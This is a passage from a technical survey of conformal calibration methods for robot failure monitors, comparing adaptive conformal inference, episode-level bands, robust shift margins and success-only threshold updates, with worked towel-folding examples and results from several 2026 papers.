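where V is the total distance the ideal level moves during the interval. The first term is the cost of learning and the second is the cost of change. If the ideal level moves a lot within a short interval, the bound is weak.

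This bounds the loss, and deriving a bound on error probabilities from it requires assumptions about how smoothly the scores are distributed. The method's long-run guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem. Its long-run error rate converges exactly to α only if two of its settings shrink toward zero, which would make it slow to react. With constant settings, Gibbs and Candès found a bias that they consider too small to matter in practice.

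They also tested whether the method was merely correcting its past mistakes. If it were, it should make too few errors when the level is low and too many when it is high. On daily volatility data for four stocks, the error rate was close to the 10% target at most levels. The error rate over moving windows of 500 days also varied about as much as it would if errors were independent with probability 10%. This is good evidence that the method can track real data, but we can't infer from stock prices how a robot's scores behave within an episode.

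In the same paper's simulations, Bastani and colleagues' algorithm did slightly better when the distribution was constant, but it adapted poorly to changes because its record of past performance gives old data too much weight.

Bhatnagar and colleagues extend the loss guarantee to intervals of every length at once. Their method starts a new learner at every step, gives each one a limited lifetime and combines those still active. For intervals of length k, the regret grows slightly faster than √k. This guarantee is weak for short intervals, since at 25 steps √k is already a fifth of k, before multiplying by any constants.

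### Shrinking the step size

Angelopoulos and colleagues take a different approach and let the step size shrink over time, for example as ηₜ = t^(−0.6). If the scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold starts in that range and the step size never increases, the fraction of errors on any sequence of data is within

(B + η₁)/(η_T T)

of α. The proof is similar to the one above, but the cancellation is less complete because each update has its own step size.

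Shrinking the steps helps when the data are independent draws from one distribution. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can reach the correct quantile from any starting value, and a finite sum of squares, so that the random fluctuations die out. The threshold then converges to the correct quantile, provided there is only one, and for continuous scores the error probability at each step converges to α. This is close to a per-step guarantee, but it holds only in the limit.

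A decaying step size loosens the long-run bound. For scores between 0 and 1 and 20,000 steps, a constant step size of 0.05 keeps the fraction of errors within 0.1 percentage points of the target, while a step size of t^(−0.6) at step t keeps it within 3.8 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared shrinking and constant step sizes on electricity demand in New South Wales, which drifts over time, and on shuffled images, which do not. The long-run error rates were indistinguishable. On both datasets, the error probability at each time step stayed close to 10% with shrinking step sizes and oscillated with constant ones.

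Over moving windows of 1,000 steps, however, the constant step size seemed to do better, with error rates closer to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Even a perfect threshold produces unlucky runs of errors, and the constant step size then loosens the threshold so much that an error becomes nearly impossible. This evens out the error count but makes every individual prediction worse. Someone who compared the methods by their recent error rates would therefore choose the constant step size, even though it is the worse method.

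With a small step size, the threshold takes a long time to recover when conditions change. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the step size to jump back up after a suspected change, and the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly. This requires a way to detect changes. Liang and colleagues check whether the recent error count differs from its target by more than chance would explain, and recalibrate if it does. The sum of their per-step gaps over T steps grows roughly as √((N + 1)T), where N is the number of abrupt changes, and no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do substantially better. But this result assumes independent data, and their method has no guarantee for arbitrary sequences.

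### The price of a tight average

Gui and colleagues address how tightly a method can control the long-run average without becoming unstable on well-behaved data. They require the fraction of errors to be within κT^(−β) of α for every sequence of data and every T, where κ is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the requirement stricter. ACI with a constant step size satisfies it at β = 1, the strictest setting.

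On independent data, a method can be compared with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and has an error probability of exactly α at every step. The measure is the expected number of steps on which only one of the two makes an error. For ordinary conformal prediction, recalibrated on all past scores, this number is of order √T, because the method must learn the distribution. In general, no method can do better, even if it doesn't have to guarantee long-run coverage.

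Gui and colleagues prove that, with the requirement, the lowest possible cost is of order √T for β up to 1/2 and of order T^β for larger β. The long-run guarantee therefore doesn't make the cost grow faster unless β exceeds 1/2.

The change comes at β = 1/2 because the ideal predictor's error count varies by chance. Its errors are like flips of a biased coin, so their total over T steps has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). For a 10% target and 10,000 steps, that is 30 errors around an average of 1,000. With κ = 1, the requirement allows a deviation of 100 errors at β = 0.5, which the ideal predictor will almost never exceed, but only 16 at β = 0.7, which it would often exceed. Any method that meets the stricter requirement has to override the ideal predictions repeatedly to cancel out this random variation.

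The next table gives the growth rates at 10,000 steps with all constants set to 1, so only the comparison between entries is meaningful.

| β | Allowed deviation in errors | Lowest possible cost | Cost of ACI with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 3,981 | 6,310 |

At β = 1 the lowest possible total disagreement grows in proportion to T, so the disagreement per step never shrinks to zero. This is why ACI with a constant step size can't settle even on independent data. How soon the requirement becomes restrictive depends on the constant. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, ACI always keeps the number of errors within 21 of its target. The standard deviation of the ideal predictor's error count reaches 21 after 4,900 steps, and beyond that ACI must increasingly suppress normal variation.

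ACI with shrinking steps converges more slowly than necessary. Its penalty is of order T^((1+β)/2), which exceeds the minimum for every β strictly between 0 and 1, because each new observation still moves the threshold. A simpler method reaches the minimum by using ordinary conformal prediction and intervening only when the next outcome could break the requirement. If an error would make the total too high, the method uses an infinite threshold for that step, and if avoiding an error would make the total too low, it uses a threshold below every score. In simulations with 250,000 steps, these interventions added almost no penalty at β = 0.3, and the method stayed closer to the ideal than ACI at all three values of β tested.

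The interventions use the same two thresholds as the counter. On stable data they are rare for β below 1/2, and ordinary calibration determines the quality of the predictions. If the scores change and the calibration no longer fits, the long-run average stays correct because the interventions replace the calibrated thresholds with uninformative ones. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep predictions informative under drift while still meeting the requirement on every sequence. Any solution will need some assumption about the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) cites a 2026 proof by Srinivas that no method can combine a correct average with a nontrivial guarantee on how narrow its predictions are when an adversary chooses the data.

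## How many successful episodes can a monitor interrupt while its long-run error rate is correct?

Even when the thresholds are informative, a correct long-run error rate does not limit how many episodes the monitor interrupts, because the rate is averaged over steps and a single alarm interrupts an episode. If a robot folds the towel successfully 1,000 times, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of steps might interrupt 50 of the folds or all 1,000.

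### Converting between steps and episodes

Take a successful episode of n steps. Let F be the fraction of its steps with a score above the threshold, and let A be 1 if there is at least one such step and 0 otherwise. Without an alarm, both are 0. With an alarm, A is 1 and F lies between 1/n and 1. Therefore

F ≤ A ≤ n·F,

and averaging over episodes gives

E[F] ≤ P(any alarm) ≤ min(1, n·E[F]).

The left-hand inequality turns an episode-level guarantee into one about steps. If at most 5% of successful episodes contain an alarm, the expected fraction of alarmed steps is also at most 5%. It is usually much lower, because most false alarms don't last for a whole episode. If each lasted 10 steps out of 200, only 0.25% of steps would be alarmed.

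The right-hand inequality is the only general conversion in the other direction, and it is useless for the towel, where n·E[F] is 10.

If the alarm probability is α at every step, the probability of any alarm lies between α and min(1, nα). It equals α when the alarms all fall in the same episodes and last from start to finish. If alarms at different steps were independent, it would be

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰,

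which is over 99.99%.

The exact share depends on how long the alarms last. If an interrupted episode has m alarmed steps on average, then

P(any alarm) = nα/m,

which is 10/m for the towel.

| Alarmed steps per interrupted episode | Successful episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 5% |

All five rows have the same long-run error rate, so a developer who knows only that rate can't tell which row applies.

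### A thousand towel folds under ACI

Suppose a developer runs ACI on every step and carries the level over from one episode to the next. The target and the starting level are both 0.05, and the step size is 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments. Every episode succeeds after 200 steps, and for now the monitor only logs alarms, without stopping the robot.

With these settings, the ACI bound guarantees that after T steps the fraction of alarmed steps is within 191/T of 5%. For a single episode that is 0.955, which rules out nothing, since even an alarm on every step would deviate from the target by only 0.95. A tighter upper limit applies to the first episode, which can have at most 21 alarmed steps because the level starts at 0.05. Later episodes can start with a much higher level, so they have no such limit. The fraction is certain to be within 0.05 of the target only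 after 3,820 steps, or about 19 episodes, and that still allows anything from no alarms to twice the intended rate.

After 1,000 episodes, the guarantee means that the monitor raises an alarm on between 9,809 and 10,011 of the 200,000 steps, an error rate between 4.90% and 5.01%. Since an episode can have up to 200 steps with alarms, these alarms could all fall in about 50 episodes, or they could be spread over all 1,000, with about 10 in each.

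ACI can produce both extremes. An alarm on every twentieth step interrupts every episode. The 19 steps without an alarm raise the level by 0.00475, and the alarm lowers it by the same amount, so this pattern can repeat forever. It is hard to think of a robot whose scores would make ACI interrupt only 50 episodes. The scores would have to keep falling for 19 episodes, which raises the level from 0.05 to 1, and then keep rising throughout the twentieth, when 200 alarms bring the level back to 0.05.

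The first extreme is more realistic. In the earlier example, the towel monitor's score was usually about 2 while the arms approached, 6 during the folds and 2 during the final push. If the folds take 60 of the 200 steps, they account for 30% of recent scores, so the 95% quantile lies among the scores of ordinary folds. If every episode had the same profile, the monitor would raise an alarm at 10 steps in each episode, all during the folds. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids this because it puts the threshold above the peaks of most successful folds.

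The number of interruptions therefore depends on whether scores vary more within episodes or between them. If a few unusual episodes have high scores from start to finish, most of the alarms occur in those episodes and the others have few or none. Subtracting the typical score at each step, as a functional band does, should reduce interruptions by removing the variation that all episodes share. It doesn't guarantee few interruptions, because brief random peaks could still occur in every episode.

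The developer could also divide the target by the number of steps in an episode and run ACI at 0.025%. If the level also starts at 0.025%, the monitor can raise an alarm on at most 51 steps in 1,000 episodes, so it can interrupt at most 51 episodes, whatever the scores are. But a single alarm takes the level below 0 for 3,799 steps. The threshold is infinite during that time, so the monitor can't detect any failure for about 19 episodes. With a smaller step size, a one-step alarm may not take the level below 0, but an alarm that lasts several steps still can.

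### Why a flawless policy still receives alarms

The lower limit of 9,809 alarmed steps applies however well the robot performs. Each step without an alarm raises the level by 0.00025 and so tends to lower the threshold. If there were no alarms, the level would reach 1 after 3,800 steps, and the threshold would soon be below every possible score. An alarm is therefore certain by the twentieth episode. It will usually come much earlier, once the threshold has dropped into the normal range of scores.

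A threshold calibrated on whole episodes also interrupts some successful episodes, but it stays fixed, so these alarms become rarer if the developer later improves the policy and its scores fall. ACI would instead lower the threshold until the alarms returned.

The upper limit has a similar effect when the robot gets worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 episodes fail, each with 150 steps of unusually high scores. ACI allows at most 10,011 alarmed steps in total, so about a third of these 15,000 high-scoring steps must pass without an alarm. In the long run, ACI raises alarms on 5% of steps whether or not the robot is reliable, so an operator can't use the share of alarmed steps to tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one.

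The developer can easily remove the lower limit by capping the level at its starting value of 0.05, so that a long run without alarms no longer pushes the threshold down. The maximum of 10,011 alarmed steps still holds for every sequence of scores, because the cap can only lower the level that the update produces. The error rate then no longer has to converge to 5%, but there seems to be no reason to want a minimum number of false alarms. The cap doesn't control how the remaining alarms are spread across episodes, so the monitor could still interrupt every one.

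### When the first alarm stops the robot

If the robot stops at the first alarm, the episode has no later steps over which the error rate could average out. ACI loosens the threshold after an alarm, but this can only benefit later episodes. An interrupted episode also contributes just one alarmed step, so alarms can no longer concentrate in a few episodes.

This makes the uncapped version of ACI far worse. Suppose again that every attempt would succeed after 200 steps if left alone, and that ACI counts only the steps the robot carries out. Let C be the number of completed episodes and I the number of interrupted ones. A completed episode has 200 steps and an interrupted one has at least 1, so the robot carries out at least 200C + I steps. In the long run, 5% of all steps must be alarms, and there is one alarm per interrupted episode. This gives

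I ≥ 0.05 × (200C + I), or I ≥ 10.5C.

At least 91% of the robot's folding attempts end in a false alarm, on average within the first 20 steps, even though the monitor's long-run error rate is exactly 5%.

The episode-level guarantee is the same whether or not the robot stops, because the first alarm already settles whether an episode contains any.

Stopping the robot also hides whether the attempt would have succeeded, which matters for any method that learns from outcomes. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ACI that updates the threshold once per successful episode. In its experiments, alarms never stop an episode, so every outcome is known. If each alarm stopped the robot, the only successes on record would be episodes without an alarm. With the paper's settings, each of those would lower the threshold by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to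 1, and nothing would raise it. The threshold would fall until the monitor stopped almost every attempt.

Jadhav and colleagues tested a milder case by replaying recorded episodes. They let half of the alarmed episodes continue and withheld the outcomes of the others. This barely changed how well the monitor ranked failures above successes. But they withheld the outcomes only from the part of the monitor that computes the score. The threshold still received all of them, so the test doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate would stay correct.

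Offline tests can also misrepresent how well a monitor detects failures. Huang and colleagues count only alarms after a failure starts as detections and report earlier alarms separately. On a robot that stops at the first alarm, an earlier alarm would have ended the episode before the failure. Such an alarm may be a useful prediction or a lucky false alarm, and a recording can't always show which.

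### How far step and episode results differ in practice

In the most direct example, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on five simulated tasks. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. They built six monitors, using two methods and three layers of the model, and set each threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from 100 episodes with normal images.

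| Monitor | Steps with an active warning | New warnings per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest warnings | 2.63% | 3.32 |
| Most warnings | 4.92% | 6.05 |

All six monitors would satisfy a 5% limit on alarmed steps, but each gave more than three separate warnings per episode. The one that gave the fewest warnings was also the best at distinguishing the steps before a failure from other steps when Mahato and Ren tested all six on failed episodes with part of the image covered.

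These numbers are not false-alarm rates for successful episodes. The policy succeeded in only 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, so some of the warnings may have been correct. The robot also received a dummy action while a warning was active, which could have changed the rest of the episode. An average of 3.32 doesn't show how many episodes had no warning. The thresholds came from the same episodes as the counts, which should, if anything, make the counts lower than they would be on new episodes.

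Römer and colleagues did count interrupted successes, and found that FIPER's threshold interrupted 35% of successful episodes at an average per-step limit of 5.5%. Episodes averaged between 8 and 79 decision points, depending on the task. If alarms at these limits were independent from one decision to the next, they would interrupt roughly three quarters of the episodes. The actual share was lower, probably because scores at neighboring steps are correlated and because FIPER requires two scores to be high at once.

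When Römer and colleagues let either score alone trigger the alarm, the per-step threshold interrupted 95% of successes. The two episode-level thresholds interrupted 57% and 82%, although their combined limit averaged only 11%. Per-step calibration therefore can't fully explain the interruptions, and the test conditions and small calibration sets discussed earlier probably also contributed.

Smoothing the score reduces the gap. Römer and colleagues used the same type of per-step threshold to compare a score for the current step with a sum over recent steps. The single-step score interrupted most successful episodes, while the sum gave far fewer false alarms and detected failures only slightly later. This fits the formula above, since smoothing makes alarms last longer, so the same number of alarmed steps falls in fewer episodes.

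A paper's terminology can make step-by-step calibration hard to recognize. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its threshold as functional conformal prediction, the usual name for a band that covers whole episodes. But its formula takes a separate quantile of the scores from successful episodes at each point in time, and the monitor declares a failure the first time a score exceeds that quantile, so the guarantee holds only per step.

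Evaluating detectors by step instead of by episode can also change which one looks best. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) went through robot episodes frame by frame and marked when each failure began. They then evaluated detectors both ways, using the probability that a failing episode or step scores higher than a normal one, where 50% is chance. For one policy on new tasks, the best score from Xu and colleagues ranked episodes better than a version of SAFE did (81.1% against 69.5%) but ranked steps worse (74.5% against 81.9%). For OpenVLA on familiar tasks, one of Ma and colleagues' own detectors reached 74.5% by step but only 50.6% by episode.

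Part of the difference comes from episodes in which the robot goes wrong, recovers and succeeds. Ma and colleagues label the steps between the mistake and the recovery as failures, so an alarm during those steps counts as correct per step but as a false alarm per episode. Per-step accuracy also doesn't show whether an alarm would have interrupted an episode. A successful episode with 10 false alarms in 200 steps is 95% correct per step, but a robot that stops at the first alarm would not have finished it.

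## What happens to each guarantee when conditions change?

If someone changes the lighting or swaps the towel, new successful episodes are no longer exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so the false-alarm guarantee of a threshold calibrated in advance no longer holds. ACI's long-run guarantee holds under any change. But nobody labels each step of a robot's work as normal or failing, and without labels an ACI monitor can keep its long-run average on target by raising no alarms during failures.

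### Fixed bands in changed conditions

When the guarantee lapses, false alarms increase only if successful episodes score higher relative to the band than before. Xu and colleagues found that this happened in some cases but not others.

In simulation, the camera was raised 10 cm partway through each attempt to imitate a bump. This lowered the policy's success rate from 98% to 84% on the can task and from 77% to 53% on assembling the tool frame. The bands calibrated without the bump still worked well.

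When the towel was crumpled before the start and an unfamiliar blue spatula lay next to it, the policy's success rate on the physical robot fell from 96% to 58%. In the spill task, the robot got a green towel, although it had trained only with white and gray ones. Most monitors did worse in these conditions with their original bands. In some cases nearly every successful episode triggered an alarm, although the false-alarm limit was 5%.

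Xu and colleagues report that the robot often moved slowly or jerkily even when it completed the task, and that the scores were higher than in normal successes. They suggest that such episodes should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a robot working near people, but for an operator who only needs folded towels, the alarm would still interrupt a successful episode.

Unusual conditions alone are also a poor reason to raise a failure alarm. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA through 1,400 simulated episodes with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. The robot still succeeded in 751 of them, so a monitor that raised an alarm whenever it recognized a change would have been wrong more than half the time.

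Jadhav and colleagues measured how far a fixed band's false-alarm rate can move from its target. They trained a version of the SAFE detector and ran it on six suites of simulated tasks in which conditions kept changing. With a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% across the suites.

Recalibrating in the new conditions restores the guarantee, because the new successes are then exchangeable with later ones. Xu and colleagues also tested bands recalibrated this way. However, it is hard to collect enough successes from a policy that now fails often. At a 58% success rate, collecting 19 successes takes about 33 attempts on average, and a functional band needs more to compute its mean curve. For the crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues had 13 successes to set the width of the band. Even setting the width at the largest of the 13 deviations gives a false-alarm probability of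 1/14, or 7.1%.

A change in conditions also has to be detected. Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor that runs a statistical test for drift and, when the test fires, retrains itself and recalibrates on recent episodes. On one suite, the test fired a median of 17 episodes late. On all six suites, this monitor was worse at telling failures from successes than one that never retrained, presumably because each retraining discarded most of what it had learned.

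### Allowing for a shift of limited size

A developer who expects a change and can bound its size can build in a margin beforehand. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) does this for predicting whether a robot will satisfy a requirement written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the arm always moves slowly near a person". The correction changes only the rank argument, so it also applies to a failure monitor that ranks the peaks of successful episodes.

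The correction is simplest when total variation distance measures the size of the shift. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the peaks of successful episodes shift by at most ε. The event that a peak exceeds the threshold can then become more likely by at most ε. If the developer calibrates at the stricter level α − ε, the false-alarm probability in the new conditions is at most

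(α − ε) + ε = α.

The stricter level requires more calibration episodes. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the minimum size formula gives:

| Largest shift allowed for (ε) | Calibration level | Successful episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 4% | 24 |
| 3% | 2% | 49 |
| 4% | 1% | 99 |
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 5% or more | None | No number is enough |

In the last row, the margin uses up the entire allowed error probability, so the only valid threshold is infinite. Zhao and colleagues derive the same limit, that the shift must be smaller than the allowed error probability.

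A shift of 5% can be physically tiny. In the paper's main experiment, a simulated arm picks up a box that starts at a random point in a square 20 cm wide. The test moves this square by 1 cm along both axes. The old and new squares overlap over (19/20)² = 90.25% of their area, so the distributions of starting points differ by a total variation distance of 9.75%. A developer who knew only this distance could not get a finite threshold with a 5% limit on false alarms.

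The scores can shift less than the episodes, but never more. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift in the scores at 5.1% for the simpler of their methods, well below their allowed error probability of 20%. The difference between the two shifts is crucial for the towel. If the spatula appears in every new episode and appeared in none of the old ones, the episodes shift by 100%, and only a bound on the shift in the scores could help.

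To get such a bound, Zhao and colleagues compared 800 simulated trajectories from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. They did this to check their theory. An operator with that many episodes from the new conditions could recalibrate on them instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in practice ε can be a tuning parameter, like the safety margins in robust control. The false-alarm limit then depends on the developer guessing ε correctly.

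The theory held when the bound on the shift was right. In a simple example based on an aircraft's altitude, the noise was increased and the resulting shift was estimated at 14.2%. The ordinary method fell short of its 80% coverage target, while the robust method met it. But a robust threshold is higher than an ordinary one from the start, so a monitor using it will usually miss more failures even if the expected change never happens.

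### Calibrating on perturbed episodes

Developers can also create the changes they expect and include them in calibration. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE in *SAFECAST*. They reran the policy with distracting objects on the table, reworded instructions, or both. They added the resulting episodes to the detector's training data, the data for calibrating its band, or both. They then tested the detectors under wider changes, which on the real robot included new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

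The evaluation used F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector separates failures from successes across thresholds. The next table gives F1 averaged over error levels from 10% to 90%. π₀ and π₀-FAST are related vision-language-action models.

| Test | Original SAFE | Perturbed calibration only | Perturbed training only | Both |
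|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.713 | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.873 |
| π₀, real robot | 0.409 | 0.448 | 0.584 | 0.541 |
| π₀-FAST, real robot | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.805 |

Perturbed episodes improve F1 more when used in training than in calibration, but using them only in calibration gave a higher ROC-AUC than using them only in training in three of the four tests. At 2% and 5%, low error levels typical for a monitor, using them only in calibration lowered F1 in all four tests, for example from 0.856 to 0.809 for OpenVLA at 5%. This is probably because successes in perturbed conditions have higher scores, which raise the band, so the monitor misses more failures.

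That could be an acceptable tradeoff for fewer false alarms, but Rajaprakash and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether the new bands meet their limits. The real-robot calibration sets were also small. Even including the perturbed episodes, they contained 23 and 31 successes, and a 2% limit requires at least 49.

In theory, calibrating on a mixture of conditions gives a guarantee for new episodes from the same mixture. If half the successful calibration episodes come from perturbed conditions and the limit is 10%, the false-alarm rate could be zero in normal conditions and 20% in perturbed ones. A robot that worked only in perturbed conditions would then have twice the intended rate. There is no guarantee for changes left out of the calibration data, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore exchangeability.

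Training and calibrating on every change a developer can think of doesn't solve this. Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried new lighting, colored and marble tabletops, and instructions written in the passive voice or with a double negative. Detectors trained and calibrated on these larger collections generally did worse than those that used only distracting objects and simple paraphrases.

### When every alarm counts as an error

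All of these methods fix the threshold before the robot starts work. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the error level during use instead, which is what ACI does.

ACI requires feedback after each step on whether it made an error. In price forecasting, the next day's price provides that feedback by showing whether it fell inside the predicted range. A failure monitor doesn't get this feedback. If the score exceeds the threshold at step 80 of a towel fold, this may be a false alarm or the start of a failure, and nobody labels the step. Running ACI on every step therefore means counting every alarm as an error, including the correct ones.

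Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the step size η is 0.05 and the target α is 5%. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The robot then drops the towel, and the score jumps to 0.9 and stays there.

| Step of the failure | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5475 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5950 | Yes |
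| 9 | 0.8800 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.9275 | No |
| 11 | 0.9250 | No |

The alarm stops after nine steps even though the robot's situation has not improved. If the failure continues, the threshold falls back to 0.9, a single alarm pushes it up again, and from then on the monitor raises an alarm on one step in 20, which is exactly the 5% target.

If the robot recovers after the ninth alarm, the threshold falls by only 0.0025 per step, so the alarm would not detect a second failure with a score of 0.8 for about 50 steps. The threshold takes 171 steps to return to 0.5, which is most of a towel-folding episode. If the developer carries the threshold over between episodes, a failure near the end of one can cause the alarm to miss a failure in the next. Resetting the threshold at the start of each episode would prevent this, but the alarm would still stop after nine steps.

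A smaller step size lengthens the alarm but also the blind period. With η at 0.005, the alarm lasts 85 steps instead of nine, and the threshold then takes about 415 steps to fall back to 0.8.

The first alarm comes as quickly as it would with a fixed threshold, so a robot that stops at once would still catch this failure. The rising threshold does more harm when the monitor only warns an operator, or when it waits for several alarms in a row to filter out noise. Failures that develop slowly are a particular problem. If the score rises by r per step and the threshold follows it, the two can stay together only if the fraction of steps with an alarm is

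α + r/η.

For a score that climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 over 200 steps, r is 0.001 and 7% of steps raise an alarm. The operator sees an isolated alarm about every 14 steps, compared with every 20 during normal operation, so a rule that waits for three alarms in a row would never trigger.

Raising the threshold after each alarm is useful when the change is harmless. If new lighting raises every score by 0.2, five alarms are enough to lift the threshold by more than that, and the long-run alarm rate stays at its target. But if a failure raises the scores by 0.2, the scores and alarms are identical, so the update raises the threshold by the same amount. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the monitor, and the most readily available is whether the episode succeeded.

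### One update per episode, and only after successes

Jadhav and colleagues built their monitor, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), around this information. The threshold τ stays constant during an episode, so a failure can't raise it while the robot is still failing. If the episode fails, τ stays the same afterwards too. If it succeeds, the monitor updates

τ ← τ + η(A − α),

where A is 1 if the episode contained an alarm and 0 if not. With their target of 10% and step size of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The first threshold comes from ordinary conformal calibration on successful episodes.

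This is ACI with a different unit and a different error. The unit is a successful episode, and the error is an alarm anywhere in it, which is the event that an episode-level guarantee bounds. The proof is the same as before. SFF restricts each episode's peak score to the range from 0 to 1, so the threshold always stays within an interval of length 1 + η. The updates add up to η times the number of false alarms above or below target. After N successes, the false-alarm rate is therefore within

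(1 + η)/(ηN) = 21/N

of 10%. In other words, the number of interrupted successes is never more than 21 away from a tenth of the total. After 1,000 successes, it lies between 79 and 121. The bound is weak early on, since it takes 210 successes to rule out a false-alarm rate above 20%.

The proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from, so the guarantee still holds when the score changes during use, as it does in SFF. SFF starts with a small network that Jadhav and colleagues train in advance to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. After each episode, it keeps most of the network fixed and refits the last layer, a weighted sum, to the outcomes so far. Episodes count equally regardless of length, but older ones count slightly less. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the original ones until enough outcomes have accumulated. The whole monitor takes about 2 milliseconds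 per planning step on one processor core of a small onboard computer.

Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on simulated household tasks. Each test began with 200 episodes in normal conditions, then conditions changed every 60 episodes without notice. The changes included dimmer light, recolored objects, a moved camera and worn gripper fingers. One condition, which they call compound drift, combined a change of light with recolored objects.

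| Monitor and period | False alarms in successful episodes (target 10%) |
|---|---|
| SFF, all conditions | 8.2% to 8.9% |
| SAFE with its fixed band, all conditions | 8.2% to 23.2% |
| SFF, first 20 episodes after a change | 9.9% to 11.7% |
| SFF, compound drift | 19% to 37% |
| Original score with SFF's threshold rule, compound drift | 14% to 28% |

The ranges cover the different suites. SFF's overall false-alarm rate was much closer to the target than the theorem requires. With 300 successes, for example, the bound allows a deviation of 7 percentage points, and the actual deviation was below 2. There was also no large burst of false alarms just after a change, which the overall rate could have hidden. The comparison with SAFE does not isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the two monitors also use different scores.

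Compound drift is the exception. Between 45% and 78% of episodes failed in this condition, so a block of 60 contained only about 13 to 33 successes, and the threshold, which moves only after a success, had few chances to adjust. Refitting the score may also have contributed. SFF does this after every episode, and a run of failures will tend to raise the predicted risk for all episodes, including successful ones. The last row of the table supports this, since the original score, which never changes, had fewer false alarms under the same rule. But its false-alarm rate was still above the target, so refitting can't be the whole explanation.

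### Why failures should not move the threshold

Jadhav and colleagues tried updating the threshold after every episode, whatever its outcome, on one suite with the same target and step size. This method needs no labels.

| Threshold update | False alarms | Failures with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| After successes only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| After every episode | 0.5% | 29.4% |

The second rule treats a correct alarm as an error, just as ACI does when it runs on every step. It therefore fixes the share of all episodes that contain an alarm. Let f be the share of episodes that fail, D the share of failures with an alarm and F the false-alarm rate. In the long run,

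f·D + (1 − f)·F = α.

The paper doesn't give this equation, but its results fit the equation if f is about 33%, which is plausible for this suite. Failures then contribute 0.33 × 0.294 = 9.7 percentage points and successes contribute 0.3, adding up to the 10% target.

The equation also shows that the score was not to blame for the low detection rate. If a third of episodes fail and only a tenth may contain an alarm, no monitor can catch more than about 30% of failures, even if it never raises a false alarm. The monitor came very close to that ceiling. For other failure rates, the same target of 10% gives these limits:

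| Episodes that fail | Highest possible detection rate | False-alarm rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 33% | 30% | 0% |
| 78% | 13% | 0% |

A rule of this kind works well only if the target happens to match the failure rate. A change of conditions usually alters the failure rate, and when failures become more common, the rule catches a smaller share of them. In the test above, the success-only rule had to raise an alarm in about 37% of all episodes to catch most of the failures.

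The 94% needs some qualification because every failed episode in these simulations runs to the time limit, so a monitor can catch failures simply by flagging episodes that take too long. Jadhav and colleagues report that elapsed time alone would catch every failure on this suite, with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. Such alarms come too late to be of much use, so Jadhav and colleagues also counted alarms raised within the length of the shortest successful episode of the same task. On their main test suite, SFF caught 48% of failures within that time, compared with 39% for the original score under the same threshold rule, and it had fewer early false alarms (7.3% against 9.0%).

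### Limits of the success-only rule

The bound of 21/N applies to the false-alarm rate over all successes so far, and it only loosely limits the rate in any one condition. Suppose a robot succeeds 900 times in normal conditions, with false alarms in 8% of those episodes, and 100 times in poor light, with false alarms in 30%. The overall rate is 10.2%, almost exactly on target. In a block of 60 episodes with 14 successes, false alarms in all 14 can be consistent with the bound, because it allows 21 more false alarms than the target number. The high rates under compound drift therefore don't contradict the theorem.

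The rule also needs a correct label for every episode. Jadhav and colleagues tested wrong, late and missing labels, but only for the part of SFF that refits the score. Errors in the labels used to update the threshold could matter more. Suppose a third of episodes fail, the monitor catches 94% of them, and the operator records one failure in five as a success. Alarms on these mislabeled failures would count as false alarms and use up about 85% of the number the rule permits. The threshold would then rise, and the monitor would catch fewer failures and interrupt hardly any real successes, much as it would if the threshold were updated after every episode.

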